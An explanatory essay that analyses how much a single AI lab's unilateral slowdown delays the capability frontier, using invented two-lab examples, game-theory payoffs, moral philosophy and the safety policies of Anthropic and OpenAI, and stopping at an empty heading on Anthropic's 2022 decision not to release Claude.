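# If One AI Lab Slows Down Alone: How Much It Delays the Frontier

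## What it means for one lab to be replaceable

An AI company is replaceable to the extent that other companies would soon build whatever it declined to build. The question comes up in debates over the pace of AI because people inside the leading companies say none of them can realistically slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of their employees wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow unilaterally. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks losing.

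The comparison covers what the slowing company loses, but not what the rest of the world gains, which depends on how much later the capability arrives because one company held back. A company that gives up its lead can delay a dangerous capability by months or not at all, depending on how close its competitors were and what they do once they see it hesitate.

### Frontier labs

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability any developer has reached at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near that level. Fortune (2026) used the term for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same three companies lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell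 and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Small differences on the index do not settle who leads. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169, and Epoch estimated a 72 percent probability that Astra was more capable.

Other lists are longer. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). California's law SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later modifications, and a "large" one as a frontier developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum,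 *California's SB 53*). The compute threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances, so a company can meet the legal definition while being well behind the leading labs.

None of these lists is quite enough to identify who would replace a leading lab that stopped. The replacement is whoever would have reached the same point next, and that could be a company outside California's reach and outside the accord. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) came from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart reported that on cybersecurity it roughly matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

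### Training, internal use and release

A lab can hold a model back at training, internal use or release. Training is the computation that produces the model. It starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data, and continues through shorter stages that shape its skills and behaviour. Internal use begins when the lab's staff start using the model. Release makes it available to customers or the public, as a service or a download.

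Internal use gets the least attention and may matter most for the pace of progress. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This differs from development, when the system is not yet doing any work, and from release. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company can also let an internal model do things it would never let a customer's chatbot do, such as read the company's private code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that internal systems might run with fewer safety constraints than released ones, and perhaps with less testing, but it labels this as speculation because outsiders cannot observe internal use.

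Much of this internal work is AI research. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the company's model Claude has a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They conclude that how a company uses its best model internally today affects which models the public gets later, and when.

The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on which step the lab postpones. If it postpones pretraining, nobody has the new model, including its own staff. If it postpones internal use, the model exists but the lab's researchers keep working with an older one. If it postpones release, customers wait and rivals can't learn from the model's outputs, but the lab's own researchers may be using it every day.

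In the last case, the lab has trained a model but not released it, so it has already moved the frontier and has delayed only public access. The arithmetic below can also measure how long the public waits for a comparable model from anyone, provided the calculation uses release dates throughout and doesn't mix them with training dates.

### Measuring a delay

Suppose a lab postpones a training run by six months. Those six months are the *step delay*, the time for which the lab holds back the particular step. The *own delay* is how much later that lab reaches a given capability as a result. The *frontier delay* is how much later any lab at all reaches it as a result. *Pass-through* relates what the world got to what the lab did:

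pass-through = frontier delay ÷ step delay

At zero, competitors have replaced the lab completely. At 100 percent, every month of holding back has postponed the capability by a month.

Only the step delay is easy to observe, and even that often rests on the company's word. Because the other definitions include the words "as a result", applying them requires estimating when the lab, or its rivals, would have arrived had the lab gone ahead. It is also hard to establish when capabilities actually arrived. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use doesn't produce the user reports, outside analysis and press coverage that follow a release. Anyone estimating pass-through therefore relies on rivals' release dates, forecasting models or what the companies choose to disclose.

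A delay can shrink in two places, and one of them is inside the lab. Postponing one step rarely stops everything else. Researchers go on testing ideas, preparing data and improving their methods, perhaps with computing power freed by the postponed run, so the run starts with better methods and data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week delay to pretraining with other research continuing. Eli Lifland of the group reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Read as an own delay, that is 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay's effect, and nobody can check the forecast yet, but only a very large correction would bring two or three days close to six weeks.

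The other place is outside, where rivals fill the gap. Whatever own delay remains counts for the world only until some other lab reaches the same capability. Provided the own delay is not zero, pass-through splits into two factors:

pass-through = (own delay ÷ step delay) × (frontier delay ÷ own delay)

The left-hand factor is the share of the step that becomes the lab's own delay, and the right-hand factor is the share of that own delay that remains after competition. If the left-hand factor is small, even a lab with no rivals could announce a long delay and hardly change the date. People who argue about whether restraint is futile often consider only competition.

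### An example with two labs

In this example, which uses invented numbers, lab A would reach some capability in month 12 and lab B in month 15. A then holds back for six months. We assume for now that this delays A by the full six months, to month 18. B keeps to its schedule and arrives first, in month 15. The frontier is delayed by three months, half the time A held back, so pass-through is 50 percent.

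If B holds back for six months instead, B arrives in month 21. A still arrives in month 12, so the frontier is not delayed.

The 50 percent is a slightly misleading average. If A had delayed by only two months, it would have arrived in month 14, still ahead of B, with a pass-through of 100 percent. Each month that A waits delays the frontier by a month until B catches up, after which further waiting adds no delay. As long as the rival keeps to its schedule, a leader delays the frontier by the length of its own delay or its lead (the time between its arrival and the next lab's), whichever is shorter. A three-month lead is plausible. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei describes the US frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

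The same rule explains why a shorter delay inside the lab sometimes doesn't change the frontier delay. If A's research continues during the six months, A is delayed by only four months and would arrive in month 16. B still arrives first, in month 15, so the frontier delay is still three months. A's own delay is two thirds of the six months, and the frontier delay is three quarters of A's delay, which is again half of the six months.

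The example so far assumes that B learns nothing from A, which is unrealistic. Labs learn from one another through publications, staff who change employers, theft, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose B had been counting on some of this. With no new model from A to copy, B has to do more of the work itself and arrives in month 17, so the frontier is now delayed by five months.

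In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this mechanism to argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Their argument concerns a government that slows all the American companies together. It only partly applies to a single lab slowing down, because a company that copies can switch to the next-best model, and it loses less by switching when more labs are close to the frontier.

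Spillover from A's slowdown can also speed B up. Researchers who joined A to work on the most advanced models may move to B rather than wait six months, bringing their know-how with them. Customers who need the new capability may also sign with B, giving it more money for chips. If B then reaches that capability in month 13, the frontier is delayed by only one month.

| Invented case | A arrives | B arrives | Frontier delay | Pass-through |
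|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab holds back | month 12 | month 15 | none | does not apply |
| A holds back two months | month 14 | month 15 | 2 months | 100% |
| A holds back six months | month 18 | month 15 | 3 months | 50% |
| B holds back six months | month 12 | month 21 | none | 0% |
| A holds back six months, and B had relied on copying | month 18 | month 17 | 5 months | 83% |
| A holds back six months, and its staff and customers move to B | month 18 | month 13 | 1 month | 17% |

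The step is six months in four of these rows, but the result ranges from zero to five months, so an estimate of pass-through is mostly an estimate of how the other labs behave.

### More than all of it, or less than nothing

Pass-through can exceed 100 percent, but copying alone cannot push it that high. If the lab that holds back would have been first, the frontier delay cannot be longer than the lab's own delay, because the lab itself arrives when its own delay ends. In that case, pass-through exceeds 100 percent only if the lab's own delay grows longer than the step and rivals are too slow to fill the gap.

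One way this can happen is for rivals to join in. Suppose A stops for two months and B, which had wanted to slow down but did not dare, stops too. Because B is no longer closing in, A can extend its stop, and the capability arrives in month 17. A's original two-month stop has led to a five-month delay, a pass-through of 250 percent. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the kind of pressure that would have to ease for this to work, but it calls for an international effort with government support and does not predict that one company's example would be enough.

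A lab's own delay can also grow when the step that causes it is repeated. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a lab may not use a new model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect on the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 60-day wait postponed it by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But the wait recurs with every new model, and each late model is also late to help build its successor. The resulting delay is roughly twice the length of a single wait, but it would be a smaller multiple of all the waits added together.

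If pass-through is negative, the lab's restraint brings the capability forward. B might see a chance to take first place, use that prospect to raise more money, hire A's impatient researchers and arrive in month 11. The frontier delay is then minus one month, and pass-through is about minus 17 percent. This argument rests on incentives and assumes that B wasn't already moving as fast as it could. If a lab already spends all it can on chips and staff, a competitor's pause can't speed it up much unless the pause frees people or computing power that the lab lacked.

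The result for the trailing lab also depends on how its rival reacts. B's slowdown leaves the frontier unaffected only if A continues at the same speed. If A had been hurrying because B was close behind, A might slow down too.

### When the date stays and the leader changes

If the two labs are instead almost level, with A due in month 12 and B a few days later, a six-month delay by A sets the frontier back by only those few days. Pass-through is close to zero. But B now has the most capable model in the world, and it decides how thoroughly to test the model, who may use it, whether to publish the weights, and how soon to use it to develop its successor.

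Amodei has based much of the case for Anthropic's existence on this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that a careful company can draw others into a "Race to the Top", partly through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He says this works better when a company is ahead, though it still works to some extent from behind. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

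This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and it supports the conclusion that his company should stay at or near the front, which suits the company. He gives no measure of either effect. But the general point doesn't depend on Anthropic being the more careful lab. If A holds back, B can reach the same capability on nearly the same date, which is worse if A takes more precautions than B and better if B takes more. A lab that is three months ahead can also spend up to three months on testing and security before anyone overtakes it, but it loses that option once it falls behind.

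## The argument that someone else will do it

Companies rarely discuss pass-through in those terms. Their executives say that if they held back, somebody else would build the same thing anyway. They are claiming that pass-through is close to zero, and also making a claim about who would take their place. Weapons scientists and arms exporters were already using this argument in the 1970s, when several philosophers took it up. The philosophers' cases help show which parts of it hold.

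### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A rival can take the same step.
2. If the lab holds back, the rival will take the step soon.
3. The rival will take it no more safely than the lab would have.
4. Holding back costs the lab money, staff or influence.

Therefore, holding back costs the lab something and gains the world nothing.

Whether a rival *can* take the step depends on its chips, staff and know-how. It seems safe to assume that rivals can match a lab's general capability, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score within a few points of one another on Epoch's index. It is less safe to assume that they can reproduce a method only one lab has discovered.

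Saying whether the rival *will* do it, and how soon, means forecasting other people's decisions. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei adds that the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, even if every American company stopped, a Chinese developer could reach the same point within about a year, unless it had been relying on copying American models. But catching up would still take time, so a lab with a three-month lead should conclude at most that the gain is too small to justify slowing down, and to show this it has to estimate what three months are worth.

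Whether holding back is harmful or merely pointless depends on the claim about safety. A lab is badly placed to judge that claim, because it knows its own precautions firsthand but its competitors' mostly from what they publish.

The argument also assumes that the rival acts instead of the lab, but usually both act. OpenAI, for example, kept operating after Anthropic was founded. Two teams are then looking for the next improvement, and each has a reason to hurry. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that "competition drives progress". If they are right, an extra competitor speeds up the field, so a lab can make a difference even when others would have built the same thing without it.

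### Founding, training and releasing

People use the argument to defend founding a lab, continuing to train stronger models, and releasing a finished model now. Each decision needs different evidence.

Anyone defending the founding of a lab has to compare two worlds over many years, one with the new company and one without it. A new lab starts behind, so at first its absence would hardly delay the frontier. Its effect on other labs matters more, because it could make them hurry and its example could make them more careful. Amodei says that he and his co-founders thought Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and his evidence is the company's track record as he sees it.

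Amodei (2026) makes a shorter version of the argument in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first can happen only if nobody else builds the technology, and the second only if somebody else does. By Amodei's own account, the company next in line behind a leading American lab is usually another American lab. The worry about authoritarian powers is therefore a much better argument against a whole country stopping than against one company stopping.

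A decision to keep training depends on the next model. The relevant evidence, most of which is secret, is the size of the lab's lead, its rivals' chips and training schedules, and how much those rivals rely on copying.

Release is the easiest of the three to check. Anyone can see whether a comparable model is already on sale, and researchers can test how well its safeguards work. Anthropic made this kind of decision in 2022, when it chose not to release its first Claude. But the evidence that justifies a release doesn't justify the next training run. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, withholding this one achieves little, but that doesn't show whether any rival was about to train a stronger one.

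### Anthropic's version

Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the most explicit recent statement of this argument in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from the company's Anthropic Institute. Most of the report is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models in a repeating cycle. Near the end, they say they think more time would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

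They think a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. It would also need rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They expect this to be harder than past arms control because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and data have many other uses, and whoever continued in secret might take the lead. They acknowledge that one lab could pause immediately, but say this "accomplishes much less". It would change which lab is ahead without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing.

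Favaro and Clark want the world to have the *option* of a pause, and they write that Anthropic expects it would slow down or stop if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, which is a stronger position than theirs.

"Much less" still means some effect, and they put no figure on it. If a pause changes which lab is in front, the lab that paused must have been leading, and in the simple two-lab case its pause delays the frontier by the length of its lead. Some of their data also weakens the claim that a rival would soon fill the gap. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model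 as with no AI at all. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. But if a lab's best internal models greatly speed up its research, a rival without comparable models will need longer to take its place than past release dates suggest. This doesn't apply if rivals do have comparable models, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

By then the company had already written the argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the outside research organisation GovAI, recounts that in the original version Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company gave up that commitment on February 24, 2026.

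Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains why the company dropped its promise to act alone. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it based its decision on a forecast about its rivals.

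The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to promise that it will follow those recommendations unilaterally. It does set conditions on its own use of the argument. They apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that other companies' systems pose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish a comparison of its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. The company must therefore put its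 premises in writing, but its own staff still assess them first.

An appendix covers the case in which no rival is close and the argument therefore fails. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The February version defines "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic thus accepts that a lab nobody can quickly replace should wait. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that rivals are far behind, and rivals don't publish their progress, so Anthropic may go ahead when it is unsure.

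Anthropic goes a little further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, where it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It added this sentence in April and described the change as mostly a clarification. The sentence expresses an attitude, and nobody could hold the company to it.

One Anthropic executive explained the February decision more bluntly, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor relayed the remark and also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company credit for breaking its commitments openly. He also agreed with another commentator that Anthropic had stopped pretending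 it had red lines at which it would pause alone.

### OpenAI's version

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had built a narrower form of the argument into its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates new kinds of threat and needs safeguards even during development. But if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area of capability.

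It requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. OpenAI must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back that up.

This argument is more disciplined than the usual one because it requires a rival to have already acted, rather than a prediction that one soon will. But the other conditions still allow safeguards to weaken a lot. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI's protections stand at 10 and a careless rival releases a similar model with protections at 4. Under the clause, OpenAI could go down to 5 if it judged that the added risk was not meaningful. If every careful lab had the same clause, they could all end up just above the least careful one, and each could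 correctly say that it was still more protective than that lab.

When OpenAI published the clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it, citing Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

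In October 2026 Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for everyone to agree, even though he favoured an international regulator. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) takes this account from The Information, which relied on two people who knew what he had said at the meeting. If the account is accurate, Altman was defending only the fourth premise. The world may still gain something when a company falls behind, even if the company is right that falling behind would do it serious harm.

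### George the chemist

The best-known philosophical treatment of this argument is in Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Williams imagines George, a new chemistry PhD with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that George's refusal won't make the laboratory go away, and that the job will go instead to a man without scruples who would push the research along faster.

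Williams built the example so that all the premises are true. If George refuses, someone else will do the work at once and with more zeal, and George's family will suffer. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, has to tell George to accept and to regard the answer as obvious. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer for George. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves, so George's convictions become just one more thing to weigh against what other people plan to do. Williams holds that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. He connects this with integrity, which roughly means acting from the commitments that make us who we are.

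For a company, this means that proving another lab would do the work doesn't settle whether it should do the work itself. But the comparison with George is loose, because he objects to the laboratory's whole purpose, while the founders of an AI company don't object to AI. Williams's point applies only where a lab believes a particular step is wrong in itself, such as training a model it cannot contain. It applies more directly to employees. A researcher who joined because the company had promised to pause, and who now has to help train the next model anyway, is in a position much closer to George's.

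George's laboratory also has one vacancy, which either he or the other man will fill. The AI industry has no fixed number of places, so a second lab does not keep out a worse one merely by existing.

### Beans and bandits

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) starts from similar excuses, including one a scientist gives for doing weapons research. Glover separates two claims that people often confuse, the claim that my contribution is too small to matter and the claim that somebody else would do the thing if I didn't.

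Glover answers the claim about small contributions by imagining a hundred armed bandits who come upon a hundred villagers at lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal and plainly harms someone. The next week the bandits return, and each takes one of the hundred beans in every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers again have no lunch. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act causes a hundredth of the harm.

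This matters for any rule that lets a lab act when the added risk is not "meaningful". If ten labs each loosen their safeguards by an amount too small to measure, the combined increase in risk may be measurable. Under Glover's principle, each lab would have to count a tenth of that combined risk.

The principle doesn't refute the claim about replacement. If another bandit is waiting to eat whatever I leave, the villagers go hungry whether I join or not. Glover considers a rule he takes from the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that evil may come into the world, but not through him. A company that followed this strictly would refuse a dangerous project even if refusing made the outcome worse. A milder version would apply the rule only when the outcomes are equal. Even under this version, a lab that believed its restraint changed nothing would need to show that going ahead did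 some good.

### Miners and marksmen

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepts one part of the replacement argument and rejects another. In one of his cases, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. I could be one of the four, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself. If I go, a fifth person will take my place on the platform. Parfit says I should save the ten, because the miners will live either way, even though a quarter of the credit for saving a hundred lives would be more than ten.

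A company that uses replacement reasoning must apply it to benefits as well as harms. If rivals would have built the same model, the lab may subtract the harm they would have done with it from its own total, but it must also subtract the diseases they would have cured. The lab's net effect is the difference between its timing, safety and access and theirs.

In another case, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He limits the group to the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

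If labs A and B would reach a dangerous capability on the same day, neither can delay it alone, but together they could. By Parfit's test both belong to the group, and A can't excuse itself by saying B would have done it anyway, because B could say the same about A. If lab C is a month behind, any delay longer than a month would also require C to slow down, so C belongs to the group for those delays.

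Parfit says only that such an act *may* be wrong. The second marksman does nothing for the victim, whereas a lab might take part to make the outcome safer.

### The months before a rival arrives

The most direct objection is that rivals rarely replace a lab's work completely or immediately. A rival may follow months later, with a weaker model or a different product.

A company can answer that a few months hardly matter. Amodei has argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable and spent it on alignment (making models behave as intended). One lab with a three-month lead can provide only a fraction of that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would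 take many years of slowdown, far more than one or two.

These estimates make a single lab's contribution look small, but not zero. If a year's delay is valuable, three months are probably worth something too, particularly to people trying to secure a model or repair the software it can attack. The lab still has to weigh that benefit against what it would lose by slowing down.

### When every lab cites the others

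Labs A and B each keep training because they expect the other to, and both forecasts come true. But each lab made its forecast while racing, so neither has learned what the other would do if its rival stopped.

In *Morality* (1972), Williams warned more generally that people who do bad things to prevent worse ones invite others to do the same, and that the escalation may leave everyone worse off, even by utilitarian standards.

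The companies' reply is that the race doesn't depend on their excuses. Rivals want profit and prestige, and they would continue whatever anyone said. Whether this is right depends on what each lab would do if it could be sure that the other had stopped. Here is an invented set of payoffs for a lab that would prefer joint restraint to winning:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stops | 4 | 0 |
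| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* to it on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Stopping is better when *p* is above two thirds. A lab that puts the chance at one half will race, even though it would rather that both stopped, and its racing gives the rival a reason to race too. With these payoffs, the prediction that the rival will race is self-fulfilling, and better verification could change the result by raising *p*.

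If the payoff for racing while the rival stops rises from 3 to 5, racing is better at every value of *p*, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance won't help in that case, and only changing the payoffs will, for example through a law or a penalty.

Anthropic says it expects it would pause if others verifiably did, which is how a lab with the payoffs in the table would act. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also treats slowing down as a joint task, calling for collective action among the labs and government measures that shift incentives and help with monitoring. If both companies mean it, the self-fulfilling version of the argument is closer to the truth than their executives' remarks about competitors suggest. But such statements are easy to make, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to make them too.

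### Whether stopping one lab helps to stop all

A further objection is that one lab's pause would make a general pause easier. It would leave fewer companies to persuade, show that a lab can stop and survive, and take away one excuse the remaining labs have for continuing. It would also give governments a working example to copy.

There is little evidence for this. Lifland makes the closest argument, but it concerns a pause by a whole country. He and his colleagues want AI research paused as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international deal. A foreign government might infer much less from one company's decision to pause, if its domestic competitors ignored it, than from a halt by the whole American industry.

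Favaro and Clark take the opposite view, writing that a unilateral pause would not start the wider deliberation. Such a pause could also backfire, because once the leader has stopped, the next lab would have a lead to protect and may be harder to persuade. Officials may also become less interested in advice from the lab that stopped.

Even a small chance that a pause leads other labs to slow down can matter. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are large, and says a nuclear engineer who ignored one-in-a-million risks would be seriously mistaken. Suppose one lab's pause has a 5 percent chance of setting off a joint slowdown that delays the frontier by a year. That adds an expected delay of about 18 days to whatever delay the lab causes directly. But the calculation also has to include the chance that the pause makes other labs less willing to slow down, and nobody has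 a good estimate of either chance.

A lab gives up less by promising to stop if others do than by stopping, and the promise might start the same process. Favaro and Clark's wording is close to such a promise, but it describes what Anthropic expects it would do rather than committing the company to it, and it depends on a verification system that does not yet exist.

### Responsibility when another would have acted

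A getaway driver can't defend himself in court by proving that the gang had a second driver ready. He is still responsible for his part in the robbery. By the same reasoning, a company whose model helps someone build a weapon is partly responsible for the result, even if a competitor's model would have helped too.

The reply is that a lab may be fully responsible for what its model does and still have been right to build it, if every alternative was worse. The likelihood that another lab would build a similar model would then be a reason for the decision, but not an excuse for its results. Anthropic partly accepts this, and promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add only a limited amount to the total risk.

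That is a useful safeguard against the excuse. It leaves the company free to publish a large number and carry on.

### Leaving the field to the careless

In their best reply, the labs concede that their conduct makes a difference. They can argue that a careful company that withdraws leaves the frontier to less careful ones, and the world loses its safety research, its influence on regulation and its example. The older chemist had the same worry about the zealous candidate, and it underlies both Anthropic's February revision and Amodei's "race to the top".

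The argument that someone else will do it can be a good one, but only if the lab is more careful than whoever would replace it, and every lab can believe that about itself. If the heads of three companies each think theirs is the safest, at least two of them are wrong. The lab also has to stay careful under competition, but the argument tends to justify giving up precautions to keep up with rivals. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone so that it could remain a responsible developer at the frontier, and that promise was one of the things that set it apart from other companies. A lab that keeps giving up precautions to stay at the frontier has less and less reason to be there.

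The benefit must also outweigh any acceleration the lab causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent if the careful lab leads and 10 percent if the careless one does. On these numbers alone, the careful lab should stay. But suppose its presence also speeds up the race by a year, and an extra year of safety work would lower the risk under the careless lab by three percentage points. The risk is then 7 percent if the careful lab withdraws and 8 percent if it stays. Nobody knows the real figures, and a small change in any of them can reverse the answer.

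Even where the reply succeeds, it only justifies a company staying in business with good researchers and a strong model. It doesn't show that the company must start its next training run in November instead of January, or release a model before the safeguards are ready. A lab can delay either and stay in business, provided it doesn't fall so far behind that its customers and staff leave. Amodei himself writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If the argument about rivals is right, stopping alone would do no more good then than it does today, so a lab that means to honour such a limit has already accepted that the argument isn't always a good enough reason to continue.

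## Anthropic's unreleased chatbot of 2022

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 14, 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei cites the decision to wait when people doubt that the company would put safety ahead of its own interests, and he thinks it probably gained the world a few months. Enough dates are now public to work out how large the gain could have been.

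### The sequence

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

TIME's 2024 profile of Amodei says Anthropic finished the model in the summer of 2022. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave yet another date in the Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (August 2025). According to the transcript in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, he said Anthropic had a version of Claude running in Slack "maybe nine months" before ChatGPT, or around the end of February 2022. Moments later he agreed that they were talking about that summer. The dates may not conflict, because a lab can have a usable version months before it considers a model finished,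 but they leave the start of the delay uncertain by about six months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins recruiting outside testers |
| Mid-November 2022 | OpenAI's executives tell staff to release a chatbot within two weeks |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Anthropic begins a limited test of Claude |
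| March 14, 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Google releases its chatbot Bard |

The later dates are more certain. OpenAI gave the August date in its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model. Kevin Roose reported the November order in the New York Times, and Picciano (2023) reprinted his report in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. The Edge Malaysia mentioned the January test. Willison (2023) recorded the March release in *Introducing Claude*, when Anthropic offered the model and a second version, Claude Instant, through a chat page and to software developers.

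### How good the model was, and who had seen it

Neither Amodei nor Brown gives test scores for the 2022 model in these accounts. The best clue is the company's remark that the gap had narrowed by March 2023. If so, Claude was presumably better in 2022 than anything the public could use.

Claude may have been at the frontier for a few months at most, and perhaps never. OpenAI had GPT-4 from August 2022. GPT-4 was considerably stronger than the model behind ChatGPT, and even Anthropic's next model, Claude 2, did not match it.

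Some outsiders had tried Claude. Brown's interviewers, who work at the start-up investor Y Combinator, remembered having it in their company's Slack and thought it was "really cool". Amodei has also said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". He may have meant that they had seen Claude, in which case it was no longer secret, or only that they had similar models of their own, in which case Anthropic was not the only company that could have started a race.

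### Amodei's account

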